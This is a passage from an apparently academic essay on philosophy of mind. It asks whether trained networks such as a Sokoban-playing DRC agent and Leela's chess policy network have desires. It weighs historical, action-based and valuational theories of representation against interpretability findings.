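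This is a strong reply to the demand that values actually change, but it is less successful against the demand that the agent represent them. The parent's desire stays constant, but it competes with others. She will give up sleep, money and probably her job for the child, and we can judge how much the child's life is worth to her by how much she gives up. A represented value can therefore be seen in trade-offs even when it never changes. The DRC's training gave it no targets of different worth to choose between, so it has had little opportunity to show similar trade-offs. This leaves its desire unproven rather than disproven. As Haas notes, the action-based theory also has difficulty explaining why people act out of duty, or how they can have desires about the past.

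On Fred Dretske's theory, as Butlin presents it, action is behaviour governed by thought, and thought can come to govern behaviour only through learning. An internal state has to correlate with some feature of the environment, and the system has to learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Its visual state comes to cause pecking because that state correlates with red pellets, so what the state represents helps to explain what the bird does.

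Dennett asked why learning should matter here, when evolution or a designer could have set up the same arrangement. Butlin replies that if learning were not required, thermostats and certain plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer. The plant must therefore contain some state that tracks the season and causes the change, but nobody is inclined to attribute the change to thought.

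The DRC does well by this standard for beliefs. Some of its channels correlate with the positions of targets, and during training it learned to extend routes from those positions because boxes on targets brought reward. A parallel standard for desires would require a state that represents the value of an outcome and that came to control behaviour because it represented that value.

The critic partly meets this demand. Its estimates helped determine which moves training made more likely, so what it represented helps explain how the policy came to be as it is. But it does not cause any of the trained network's moves, whereas the bird's visual state causes each peck. A representation of value that shaped the agent in the past but no longer affects it is not much like a present desire.

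The strongest objection to theories of this kind is that they give history too much weight. A network that acquired exactly the DRC's weights by chance would form the same plans and make the same moves, yet on a historical theory it would not be acting at all. Butlin accepts the same conclusion about a perfect copy of a person formed by accident in a swamp. The Sokoban experiments can't settle this dispute, because they examine what the network computes now, which would be the same whether its weights came from training or chance.

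Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, treat action grounded in beliefs and desires and coherent action that follows from a world model as separate criteria for agency. An agent's world model might therefore predict well enough for it to act coherently while we remain unsure whether the agent has desires.

The weight given to planning alone also matters in ethics. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough for an entity to matter morally for its own sake, and that "certain forms of planning, reasoning, or action-selection" might be enough for robust agency. The word "certain" is important because, if any planning were enough, a network that only pushes boxes around a grid would be a candidate for moral concern. The relevant kind of planning more plausibly involves outcomes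 that matter to the agent, and so far there is no good evidence of this in the DRC.

### When parts of a network disagree

It is harder to ascribe desires to a network when its parts favour different actions. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy network ranks a winning move highest partway through its computation but then plays a different move. In the rook puzzle, it is unclear whether we should say the network prefers capturing on g7 or moving its king.

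Humans have similar conflicts. Julia Haas, in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, uses reinforcement learning to explain how someone can judge one action to be better and still do another. Like Daw and colleagues, she proposes that the mind gives control to whichever decision system is likely to be most accurate, not to whichever predicts the most value. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man in bed remembers he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides it would be better to stay where he is, but gets up to brush them anyway. On Haas's account, his deliberation favours staying in bed, but habit takes control because it has been so reliable in this familiar situation.

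Leela's late preference for safe moves resembles this habit, because it is sensible in most positions and goes wrong in an unusual one. But it would be a mistake to call the network weak-willed. The man in bed has judged what is best, whereas Leela's value head generally did not rate these positions as winning before any move was made. Nobody has found a mechanism in the network that switches control from one system to another, and as far as anyone knows, the last layers just change the probabilities.

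Haas's approach suggests a more careful way to describe the conflict. She limits the link between preference and action to a particular decision system, and only when that system is in control. We could likewise say that look-ahead raises the probability of the rook's capture and that other learned tendencies raise the probability of the king move. This describes the influences on the choice without attributing a separate desire to each.

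Any preference we ascribe to the policy network as a whole should be for the move it actually makes, because otherwise we could not use the preference to predict or explain its behaviour. The same applies to the DRC. Its critic probably gives a higher estimate when a plan is shorter, even where the network keeps the longer route. On the valuational theory, we might say that the network wanted the shorter route. But if a desire has to guide action, the critic's estimate does not show what the network wants.

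Attributions of desire also depend on which system is meant. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent, and that as the mechanisms for choosing behaviour become more complex, there is a greater risk that one output will undermine what the system was trying to achieve with another. In the complete chess engine, search helps to prevent this, since it finds the winning move in nearly all the forgotten puzzles. We can therefore say that the engine prefers the winning move in these positions while its policy network, playing alone, prefers a different one. These attributions are consistent because they apply to two different systems, even though the systems share a part.

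The network might prefer the king move because it avoids danger to the king, or because the position contains a pattern that has come to trigger quiet moves. The definition from Ward and colleagues suggests a way to test this. Researchers could add a defending piece that makes the king as safe after the rook's capture as after the king move, while keeping the suspected pattern on the board. If the network then made the capture, we would have some reason to say that it had moved its king for safety. If it still moved the king, the move would look more like a habit.
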